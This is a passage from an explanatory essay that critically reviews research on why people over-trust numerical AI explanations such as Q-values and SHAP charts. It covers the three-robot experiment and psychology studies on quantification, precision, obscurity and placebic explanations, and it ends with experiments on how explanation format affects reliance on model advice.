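Random ranking would have given each robot a third of the first places for intelligence. Students ranked the numerical robot first about that often, and crowdworkers did so less often. Most people in both groups chose a robot that used words.

Of the five measures, confidence in a robot's ability to do its task is the closest to trust, and the numerical robot didn't score highest on it in either group. Crowdworkers had less confidence in the numerical robot than in either of the others. Students had about as much confidence in it as in the action-stating robot, even though they thought it was more intelligent. Thinking a system is intelligent is evidently not the same as being willing to depend on it, and this experiment gives much better evidence that numbers make a robot seem intelligent than that they make people willing to depend on it.

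### Whether the groups differed

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the students were more inclined than the crowdworkers to trust numbers. The intelligence rankings of the numerical robot don't establish this, because the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178). The students did rank the action-stating robot lower than the crowdworkers did (p = 0.031). According to estimates in the appendix, about 53% of students and 36% of crowdworkers considered it the least intelligent of the three.

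Comments in the preprint show that several students thought the action-stating robot was very simple. One correctly supposed that its sentences were "print-statements triggered by an action", meaning fixed phrases. Because the students had to rank the three robots, a low opinion of one raised the ranking of the others. The numerical robot may therefore have ranked above the action-stating robot partly because students knew how easy it is to program a machine to say "I will move right". The published version leaves out this part of the findings, which makes the students' preference look more like pure admiration for numbers.

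The most direct test compares the gap between the numerical robot and the action-stating robot in the two groups. The preprint's appendix gives p = 0.014 for this test, so the gap probably differed. But the analysis treats each person's three ranks as independent, although ranking one robot first pushes the others down. A rough correction raises p to about 0.04, which is still suggestive but not strong evidence.

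The finding that crowdworkers had no preference on intelligence is also less certain than it looks. The main test found no differences among the three robots, so the researchers didn't compare pairs. But in the appendix's regression, crowdworkers ranked the reason-giving robot above the numerical one (p = 0.004, or about 0.02 after the same correction). With perhaps only 53 people, the safest reading is that the numbers lowered the robot's rankings less on intelligence than on the other questions.

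Even a real difference between the groups might not come from training in AI. Ehsan and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to have an AI background, and they acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in their familiarity with technology and their use of AI. They did check that age and level of education were similar, which matters because *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier evidence that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust AI systems. The comparison between robots within each group is more reliable because every participant saw all three.

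### Two routes to faith in numbers

Most of the evidence for unwarranted faith in numbers comes from the participants' written reasons. Ehsan and colleagues sorted these reasons into themes and concluded that the two groups relied on different heuristics.

Students associated mathematics with logic. One assumed that the numerical robot used some sort of algorithm, and another wrote that its mathematics made it more trustworthy. A third thought the robot "should theoretically succeed more than the others", although all three robots had just taken the same steps. Some of these students thought well of the robot because they could see that there was a calculation, even though they admitted that they didn't follow its logic.

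Students also expected to use the numbers to find faults or predict what the robot would do, either immediately or once they had worked out what the numbers meant. One believed that pen and paper would be enough to find patterns. Another wrote that engineers want to fix things and that numbers, unlike language, are "concrete and objective". The researchers suspect that this expectation comes from coursework, in which numbers usually have a meaning that students can discover with some effort.

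Some crowdworkers took their failure to understand the numbers as evidence that the robot was intelligent. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Others mentioned an "aura of higher intelligence" or called the numbers cryptic. By this heuristic, a clearer explanation would make the robot seem less intelligent, though a student who associated mathematics with logic would have no reason to think so.

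The two heuristics overlap more than this contrast suggests. Several crowdworkers said that numbers were precise, and one thought the robot must be "calculating everything", which is close to what the students wrote. Some students also mentioned an aura of intelligence. Perhaps many people in both groups believed that calculation is a sign of intelligence, and the students also expected that they could read the calculation if they tried.

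The researchers don't report how many people used each heuristic. They quote five crowdworkers who connected intelligence with mystery or incomprehensibility, which would be about one in ten of a group of 53. Others may have thought the same, but the quote about not understanding the output doesn't show what the whole group thought.

These also may not have been heuristics in the sense of quick, automatic judgments. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they were postulating the reasons for the differences, and they leave testing the mechanisms to future research. Participants spent about half an hour on the study and wrote their reasons after choosing a ranking. Some may have chosen on a vague impression and then looked for something to write. A time limit on some of the rankings would help separate first impressions from considered opinions.

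### From "it shows numbers" to "it is intelligent"

The students' reasoning needs several premises, which they rarely spelled out:

1. The robot shows numbers.
2. The numbers come from a calculation that determines its actions.
3. The other robots choose their actions in a less mathematical way.
4. A robot that chooses its actions more mathematically is more intelligent.

The second premise was true, but the students had no way to check it. The display would have looked just as technical if it had shown random digits or the temperatures of the robot's motors. So although they were right about this robot, they didn't necessarily have good evidence.

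The third premise was false because all three robots used the same Q-values to choose their actions. The researchers changed only what appeared on the screen. Participants didn't know this, but the robots' identical behaviour was a strong clue. Nor does a plain sentence imply that no calculation took place. A navigation app that displays "turn left" has calculated as much as one that lists the travel time for every possible route.

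The fourth premise is doubtful even for robots that do use different methods. A trained Q-learning robot picks the largest number in a row of its table, which a child could do. The training that filled the table is more impressive, but a row of numbers doesn't show whether the training was any good, because a badly trained robot also has Q-values and will enter the lava if the largest one is for that move.

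Some crowdworkers took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. Their reasoning depended on a different assumption, that output they couldn't understand probably came from a higher intelligence. But the numbers were hard to understand mainly because the researchers had left out the labels. With a label such as "expected reward for going right: 90", the robot would have been easier to understand and just as intelligent.

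The premise has a little truth in it, since experts often say things that outsiders can't follow. But incomprehensible output is evidence of intelligence only if intelligent systems produce it more often than simple ones do. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 30% of intelligent systems and 25% of simple ones display numbers that a layperson can't interpret. Someone who starts out thinking that a robot is equally likely to be either should become about 55% confident that it is intelligent after seeing such numbers (0.30 ÷ 0.55), which is too small a change to justify trusting it with the food supply.

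The experiment makes this reasoning look somewhat worse than it was. The sensible answer to the intelligence question was a tie, which participants weren't allowed to give. The question also told them to judge intelligence by the explanations. Someone who thought all three robots were equally intelligent still had to put one first, and may have used the numbers as a tiebreaker without putting much faith in them. Rankings also don't show how intelligent participants thought each robot was, so a student could have ranked the numerical robot second and considered all three stupid.

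The rankings are still informative, because no robot would have done consistently better than another if people had broken ties arbitrarily. The students' rankings show which features they treat as signs of intelligence when they have no other information, but not how much those features would matter to someone who could also look at a robot's record.

### Faith in words

Students rated the robot that gave reasons in words as more intelligent than the one that gave numbers (p = 0.021), although it was no better at crossing the lava. If it is a mistake to judge these robots' intelligence by the form of their explanations, people made it more often with words than with numbers.

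Its reasons also hadn't determined its actions. The researchers used a neural network of the kind that translates between languages to turn the robot's situation into a plausible explanation, phrased as if a human had taken the step and was thinking aloud. Some of the phrases were jokes, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" Of the explanations, only the Q-values came directly from the process that chose the actions.

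In the preprint, students said the reason-giving robot must have had a complex thought process, partly because its explanations were the longest. One thought it needed "a great deal of intelligence" to talk like that. This resembles the inference from numbers to intelligence, but is based on fluent English instead of mathematics. Ehsan and colleagues presented it as a separate finding about what people regard as humanlike and didn't describe it as unwarranted faith in words. But participants had no more evidence that the sentences reflected the robot's decisions than that the numbers did.

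The reason-giving robot differed from the numerical one in language, length, humour and content, so the experiment doesn't show that numbers are especially persuasive. A better test would compare numbers and sentences that carry the same information, such as a labelled Q-value of 90 and the sentence "going right is the best option by a wide margin".

### Uses that the designers did not intend

Ehsan and colleagues designed only the reason-giving robot to explain why it acted. The other two were there for comparison, but participants found uses for their output too. The researchers call this *appropriation*, a term from technology research for people interpreting and using a product in ways its designers didn't plan.

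Crowdworkers found the action-stating robot reassuring. One liked being able to see that it didn't announce a move to the right and then go down instead. Others took its short sentences as a sign that it knew what it was doing. Its words did match its movements, but this was weak evidence of competence. Each action triggered its own sentence, so "I will move right" would have been just as accurate if moving right took the robot into the lava.

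The students' plan to use the numbers to find faults is the other main example. Ehsan and colleagues think the students greatly overestimated the numbers' usefulness, because Q-values allow little beyond comparing the available actions. This may be too harsh on some of the students. A few worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the highest, and even fewer guessed that the numbers measured something like utility or reward. Someone who knows that much can learn from a failure. If the robot walks into the lava when "right" has the highest Q-value, the Q-values are probably wrong, and the next step is to check the training. If another action has the highest value, the fault is probably in the program that carries out the choice.

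Another student said that the numerical robot would be the most useful for debugging *if* they understood the numbers. This is reasonable, since that robot reveals more of its internal state than the others do. Faith in the numbers becomes unwarranted when someone ignores the condition and credits the robot for numbers they don't yet understand and may never understand.

The respondents in the 2020 survey who hoped that explanation charts would detect social bias made a similar mistake, though Q-values can at least help with some debugging. In both cases, people assumed the numbers were suited to the work they wanted to do.

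### How far this explains trust in SHAP

Ehsan and colleagues suggest that their findings can help explain why data scientists over-trust SHAP and similar tools. In both studies, people with technical training valued numbers they couldn't interpret. The SHAP user who didn't fully understand the values assumed they were shown for a reason, much as the students expected the numbers to be useful later.

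But the robot's numbers had no labels, whereas SHAP charts name every feature and usually show whether it raises or lowers the prediction. A data scientist who reads "age: +0.5" is therefore less likely to be impressed by a number they can't understand than to believe, wrongly, that they understand it. The participants who mistook SHAP values for the model's prediction thought they understood them, so a tendency to take incomprehensible numbers as a sign of intelligence can't account for their mistake.

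Numbers that people don't understand can also put them off. The crowdworkers had the least confidence in the numerical robot, and one SHAP user in the 2020 study reacted similarly. The students associated mathematics with logic and the ability to find faults, and this heuristic seems more likely to explain over-trust among data scientists. It would also fit the people who preferred KernelSHAP because its theory was more rigorous.

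None of the participants were working data scientists. The students were probably about halfway through their degrees, and the researchers chose them to see how training forms such habits. Professional experience might strengthen the students' faith in numbers, as Ehsan and colleagues fear, or weaken it by exposing them to numbers that turn out to be wrong. The 2020 survey slightly supports the second possibility, since people who had used machine learning for longer were less confident in the explanations.

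The headline of VentureBeat's 2021 article on the preprint, *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds*, is wrong about both the experts and the reliance. The people it calls experts were undergraduates, and they never had to rely on a robot. They watched videos and ranked the robots, but they didn't choose one for a mission or follow its advice, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. Someone who ranked the numerical robot as the most intelligent might still send a different one to fetch the food, and the confidence rankings suggest that many would.

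The robots' numbers were also genuine, so trusting them never led anyone to a worse decision. Ehsan and colleagues ask in the preprint whether students would still have trusted the numerical robot if its Q-values had been faulty. An experiment could test this by showing half the students real Q-values and the other half random digits, then having them bet on which robot will reach the depot. If both halves bet on the numerical robot equally often, their trust would come entirely from the presence of numbers. If the students with real Q-values bet more successfully, at least some of their trust would be justified.

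## Why numbers and obscure text impress people

The participants who admired the robot's row of numbers could have been reacting to several things about it. Psychologists have mostly studied these separately and outside AI, in experiments on hotel bookings, price guesses and research abstracts. It helps to keep four cues apart, all of which a SHAP chart that reads "age: +0.3047" could contain:

- *Quantification*: the chart shows a number where it could have shown a phrase, such as "age counted strongly in this applicant's favour".
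- *Precision*: the number has four decimal places where it could have had one.
- *Obscurity*: the reader can't work out what the number means.
- *Mere presence*: the screen shows an explanation, whatever it contains.

The three-robot experiment changed several cues at once, so it cannot show which one matters. A researcher could find out by changing one cue at a time: replacing the number with a phrase, rounding it, explaining it or removing it.

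### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two research abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers and the other about how a prison record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

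On average, the extra sentence raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. The effect varied a lot with the reader's field. The last column is calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
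| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson's abstract says that people with medical degrees didn't show the effect, but there were only 16 of them, so he could easily have missed it. The gap between the scientists and the people from the humanities and social science is better established (p is about 0.02). Experience of reading research didn't help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

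The experiment lacked a group that saw an irrelevant sentence without mathematics. The added sentence claimed that the researchers had developed a model, and a reader who skipped the equation might reasonably have given them credit for the extra work. So some of the 4.7 points may not be due to awe of mathematics.

### Why training might not protect AI students

The scientists in Eriksson's study were not impressed by the equation, but the AI students in the three-robot experiment considered the robot that gave numbers more intelligent than the one that only announced its moves, and both results could be right.

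The scientists in Eriksson's study could check the mathematics they saw. Anyone used to reading equations expects the text to define the symbols, and the text they read didn't. The AI students had no such test, because unlabelled numbers can look the same whether they are meaningful or random. Perhaps technical training teaches people to dismiss mathematics that fails a check, but also to provisionally trust mathematics they can't check yet.

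The students may also have had too little training. Eriksson cites a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, who gave people explanations of psychological phenomena and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of the explanations. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while experts found them no better or even worse. Students taking a neuroscience course reacted much like the non-experts. The AI students, partway through their degrees, were probably closer to those students than to the experts.

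The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because Eriksson compared abstracts with and without mathematics, while nobody in the robot study saw the same robot with and without numbers. The numerical robot may have placed second on intelligence mostly because the students thought little of the robot that only announced its moves.

Data scientists resemble Eriksson's scientists, so they should be hard to impress with nonsense, but they may still over-trust a SHAP chart because it passes the quick checks that his equation failed. The chart names every feature, and its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

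### More digits, more confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people take precise numbers as a sign of confidence. In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged how confident other people were from their supposed answers to geography questions. Someone who had answered "20.85 miles" seemed more confident than someone who had answered "21 miles".

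In the second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and then chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise figures.

Preferring precise numbers is often sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. Precision also contained information about accuracy and confidence that people's explicit confidence ratings did not capture. Someone who says the next town is "12.4 miles" away has probably measured the distance, while someone who says "about ten" probably hasn't.

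Software breaks this link because it prints however many digits the programmer chose. The last digits of "+0.3047" may be only sampling error. A reader who treats them as she would treat a person's "12.4 miles" will think the value is more exact than it is.

There is strong evidence that people accept uncertainty in advice, depending on how it is expressed. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, most participants favoured the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

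The two sets of results are compatible. An audience member who says "$60" leaves others to guess how far off the estimate might be, while an adviser who says "between $55 and $65" tells them. People may dislike rounded numbers because they suggest ignorance, and accept ranges because they show that the adviser knows how uncertain the estimate is. If so, adding a margin of error to a SHAP value needn't make people think less of it.

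How much people prefer confident advice also depends on whether they can find out how good the advice was. According to Gaertig and Simmons (2023), earlier research shows that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when feedback on accuracy isn't easy to get. People who played the price game for long enough would learn whose guesses were good. A data scientist almost never learns whether a SHAP value was accurate, so she is in the situation where false precision should be most persuasive.

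People who tend to question their first impressions may have some protection against over-trust. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* used a test of whether people resist obvious but wrong answers. People with low scores took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless there were other reasons to think the situation was predictable.

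### Extra weight for whatever has a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest body of evidence in this area, 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants. The researchers found that people who have to trade one quality against another give more weight to the one expressed as a number, a tendency they call *quantification fixation*.

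In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company, and the other was more likely to stay. Participants saw these chances either as percentages or in words, and the instructions listed the exact percentage each phrase stood for, for example "almost certain = 95%".

| Chances shown as percentages | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
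|---|---|
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

People chose in much the same way whether both chances were given as numbers or both in words, but when only one was a number, they shifted towards the engineer who did better on it. All four groups had the same information, so most of the people who shifted would presumably have chosen differently if both chances had been in the same format.

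People also gave more weight to numerals when their own money was at stake. Participants hired one of two workers and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker got right. They saw each worker's scores in a mathematics game and an angles game, one as a numeral and the other as a partly filled bar. Participants hired the worker who was better at mathematics 66.5% of the time when the mathematics score was the numeral, and 54.5% of the time when it was the bar. Mathematics scores predicted trivia performance better than angles scores did, so participants who saw the angles score as the numeral earned 6% less.

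Chang and colleagues tested several explanations for why numbers sway people. The best-supported cause was *comparison fluency*, the ease with which people can tell how much two things differ. People didn't think an attribute was more important just because it had a number. Precision wasn't the main cause either, because numbers still swayed participants who saw a price range of $25 to $45 instead of a single price of $35.

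To test this, the researchers made the numbers awkward. Participants chose between two plans for a park, one with more community benefit and one with more efficiency. With round scores such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the plan with more benefit when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0% did when it was shown as a bar. With equivalent but awkward scores such as 51/68, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%. The effect seems to have reversed with awkward numbers, though Chang and colleagues describe it as weaker. Tested on its own, the difference between 72.7% and 78.4% has a p-value of about 0.04.

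Anyone can see that a SHAP value of +0.30 is larger than one of +0.17, and by how much, without knowing that the units are log-odds or that the values depend on a reference group. People can therefore find SHAP values easy to use without understanding them.

In a nationally representative sample, 602 Americans chose which of two charities would receive a dollar. Changing which score was shown as a number raised the share choosing one charity from 25.9% to 56.0%. People's results on a test of numerical ability made no measurable difference to this shift, but the shift grew by about ten percentage points for each extra point on a six-point scale of how comfortable they felt with numbers.

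Technical training may affect over-trust in numbers differently depending on its cause, which is another way to reconcile Eriksson's results with those of the AI students. Eriksson's readers from the humanities gave credit for mathematics they probably couldn't follow, and training should reduce that. Chang and colleagues' participants gave extra weight to numbers they found easy to use, and training could strengthen that tendency if it makes people more comfortable with numbers.

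Quantification fixation is not the same as over-trust. The experiments measured choices, and Chang and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether people also consider numbers more trustworthy. The effect also occurs only when some information has a number and some doesn't. Every feature in a SHAP chart has a number, so the effect shouldn't lead people to favour one feature over another. It is more likely to make them give too little weight to information outside the chart, such as a colleague's written warning that somebody filled in the missing ages with 38.

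People are also prone to calculate when they see numbers, even when they don't need to. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, gave 3,193 people problems that contained numbers but needed no mathematics. Many calculated anyway, and raising the numerical demands of the problems led to more needless calculation and fewer correct answers. A data scientist could make the same mistake by adding up SHAP values when they need to know where the data came from.

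### Text that readers can't understand

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), Dan Sperber argues that readers often judge a text to be profound when they have failed to understand it. People normally give up on a text that doesn't make sense. But if they trust the author, they assume the text is worth the effort, and if they still can't understand it, they may conclude that the idea is too deep for them. Their admiration then gives other people a reason to trust the author, whose reputation can grow far beyond what anyone has understood.

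Something similar may happen with SHAP. One participant in the 2020 study trusted SHAP because it was popular, and so relied on other users, some of whom may have adopted it for the same reason. SHAP also has supporting theorems and a Nobel prizewinner's name, which give it the kind of authority that Sperber's argument requires.

Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues tested part of this argument by asking people to judge obscure statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. The statements were similar to "Attention and intention are the mechanics of manifestation", an example from *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. People found such nonsense more credible from the scientist, and 76% rated the scientist's version at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, according to The Swaddle's *People find nonsense credible if they think a scientist said it*.

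PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (2022) explains that the researchers call this the *Einstein effect* because people accept E = mc² on Einstein's authority without understanding it. ScienceAlert reports the researchers' suggestion that people may sometimes value such statements *because* they are incomprehensible. But comparing two sources of nonsense can only show that the source matters. Evidence that obscurity adds credibility would also require people to find a clear statement from the scientist less credible.

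Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, made that kind of comparison and got the opposite result. When he polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments to test whether the tactic works. The p-values in the table are ordinary two-sided ones, recalculated from his test statistics.

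| What made the text harder | People | Rating of easier version | Rating of harder version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in an admissions essay | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes | 39 | 6.5 (named), 4.7 (anonymous) | 5.6 (named), 4.0 (anonymous) | 0.06 |
| Original instead of simplified sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| A font that is hard to read | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
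| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

The essay ratings in the first row run from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to accept). The other rows show ratings of the author's intelligence out of 7.

Oppenheimer goes too far in calling the harm from needless complexity "extremely robust". None of the first four results is convincing alone, but they all point the same way and are fairly persuasive together.

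The Descartes experiment is the closest to a direct test of Sperber's guru effect. Half the students knew that Descartes had written the passage, and half thought the author was anonymous. If a famous name made readers take difficulty as a sign of depth, the complex translation should have done better under Descartes' name. Instead, it lowered his rating by 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for the anonymous author. But each of the four groups had only about ten people, so the experiment could have missed quite a large effect.

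Oppenheimer's readers also differed from Sperber's in that they could probably understand the texts, though they found them tiring. Oppenheimer suggests that his results may depend on well-educated students who were able to work out the meaning. Readers who work it out can see that the long words added nothing, but those who can't are unable to tell an empty text from a deep one and have to judge it by its source.

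The toner experiment shows that people's reactions also depend on what they blame for the difficulty. When readers could see that the printer was to blame, they rated the author as more intelligent, apparently because they overcorrected for it. Perhaps a reader who blames her own weak mathematics for a confusing chart overcorrects in the same way.

Oppenheimer also predicted that his results would reverse if people came to believe that hard texts tend to come from intelligent authors. Some crowdworkers in the three-robot experiment expressed almost exactly this belief when writing about the numerical robot.

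So obscurity should impress people when they trust the source, can't work out the meaning and have some reason to blame themselves. It should put them off when they expected to understand or can see that the writer could have been clearer. The SHAP user who asked whether the force plot required calipers blamed the chart and became sceptical.

### An explanation with no content

Even an empty explanation can change what people do. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people who were waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if the reason was being in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none at all, compared with 42% when the reason was being in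 a rush. People apparently listened to the reason once the favour was large enough to matter.

Eiband and colleagues applied this to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But with about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, so a larger study is needed before relying on the result.

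Other evidence suggests that explanations don't always increase trust. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw feature attributions trusted the AI no more than people who saw only its verdict.

The evidence on charts is similarly mixed. In *Blinded with Science* (2016), Tal and Wansink described a new drug to people and showed some of them a simple chart that repeated information from the text. About 97% of those who saw the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. This looked like good evidence that a chart persuades people just by looking scientific.

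Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) then tried and failed to replicate the result in four experiments with 623 people. The text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. They had also suspected that the original chart persuaded people by helping them understand how well the drug worked, and they found signs of a very small effect of this kind. Given the larger samples, it seems unlikely that a plain chart reliably persuades people by its presence alone. The data scientists who felt reassured by charts in the 2020 study may have been responding to something else, such as being able to inspect the model.

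A different effect may explain why people think they understand such charts. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown people how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

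A SHAP chart seems well suited to producing this illusion because it lists the parts of a prediction without showing how the model combines them. The illusion could explain the overconfidence in the 2020 study, but nobody asked those participants to rate their understanding again after trying to define the score. If the illusion was at work, a second rating should have been lower than the first.

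### Numbers for people who must justify themselves

In all these experiments, individuals judge numbers for themselves. The historian Theodore Porter studies why institutions use them, and argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed strict rules for calculating costs and benefits because powerful opponents were attacking its decisions. Victorian actuaries in Britain, who had more standing, resisted fixed rules and insisted that expert judgement was necessary.

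On this account, a loan officer can use SHAP without being in awe of it. If she refuses an applicant and says the file "didn't look right", an auditor can accuse her of prejudice, but if she cites "missed payments: −0.8", she seems to be reporting a result rather than making a decision. She might cite the number even if she privately thinks it means very little, so a questionnaire about trust wouldn't detect her reliance on it.

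Porter's evidence is historical, so it can't show how common this motive is among people who use SHAP. It does suggest that better training may not be enough, because bank officers who had been taught exactly what SHAP values mean would still need something to show the auditor.

### Predictions for a SHAP plot

Each mechanism makes a different prediction about what would happen if somebody altered a SHAP plot or the situation in which people use it.

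| Mechanism | Change | Prediction | Who should react most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics as a mark of quality | Print the Shapley formula beside the plot | Ratings of the analysis rise | People without mathematical training |
| Precision as a mark of confidence | Show +0.3047 instead of +0.3 | People think the value has less error | People who never see the value vary between runs |
| Extra weight for numbers | Replace the values with phrases | Written warnings about the data count for more | People who feel comfortable with numbers |
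| Obscurity as a mark of depth | Remove the units and axis labels | Trust rises if people already trust SHAP, and falls otherwise | People who can't work out the meaning |
| Mere presence | Shuffle the feature names | Trust stays the same | People in a hurry, with little at stake |
| Accountability | Tell users that an auditor will ask for reasons | Use of the plot rises, but belief in it may not | Organizations whose judgement outsiders doubt |

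The shuffled charts in the 2020 survey tested the mere-presence prediction, which was only half right. Confidence in the explanations didn't measurably fall, but confidence in the model did.

The extra weight that people give to numbers seems the most plausible of the six mechanisms for explaining over-trust among data scientists. It has by far the best evidence, skill with numbers doesn't protect against it, and it should be strongest in people who like working with numbers. Awe of mathematics is less plausible for this group, given Eriksson's results. None of the six mechanisms explains misreadings, such as mistaking a SHAP value for the model's prediction.

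## How the format of an explanation changes reliance on automated decisions

Researchers can test how the format of an explanation affects whether people follow advice by giving everyone the same advice, some of it wrong, and varying only how it is explained. A better format should make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. A format that makes them follow both more often has only made the advice more persuasive.

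### Seeing a model's weights

Designers of glassbox models often expect that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers. They predicted apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model that explained 82% of the variation in prices. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but in the main comparisons both versions made the same predictions after rounding.

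People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this didn't show in their own estimates. On average, every group's estimates would have been more accurate if people had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

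The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment could sensibly have, so the two extra ones added $700,000 to its prediction. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The apartment was invented, so it had no true price, but people who worked without the model gave lower estimates than those who had it.

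Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, seeing the weights again did harm, but it made no measurable difference when a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. This fits the idea that people who saw the weights had overlooked the layout, rather than noticed it and trusted the model anyway.

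By the decision-theoretic standard of Guo and colleagues, participants probably relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments and too much for unusual ones. Showing them the model's weights didn't reduce the under-reliance and made the over-reliance worse.

The experiments didn't test SHAP, which could matter because a weight is the same for every apartment, whereas a SHAP value depends on the apartment. A waterfall plot of the three-bathroom apartment would probably have had an unusually long bar for bathrooms, which might have drawn attention to the problem. Or it might have reassured people that the model had a reason for the high price, as the peak at age 38 reassured one of the data scientists in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues.

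### Explanations and confidence scores

A *confidence score* is a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The score is *calibrated* if the model is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. People can use a calibrated confidence score directly to decide whether to follow the model's advice, whereas a SHAP value explains how the model reached its prediction.

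Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. Anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. They collected examples, including an experiment on predicting incomes by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, and the apartment experiments:

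| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, the AI would have done better without the people.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and had around 100 in each group after screening. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, a task on which the AI's advice was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test, on which the AI's advice was right 65% of the time. Everyone with AI advice saw a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words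 that LIME had identified as important. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which was not measurably different. Explanations brought no measurable gain on the other two tasks either.

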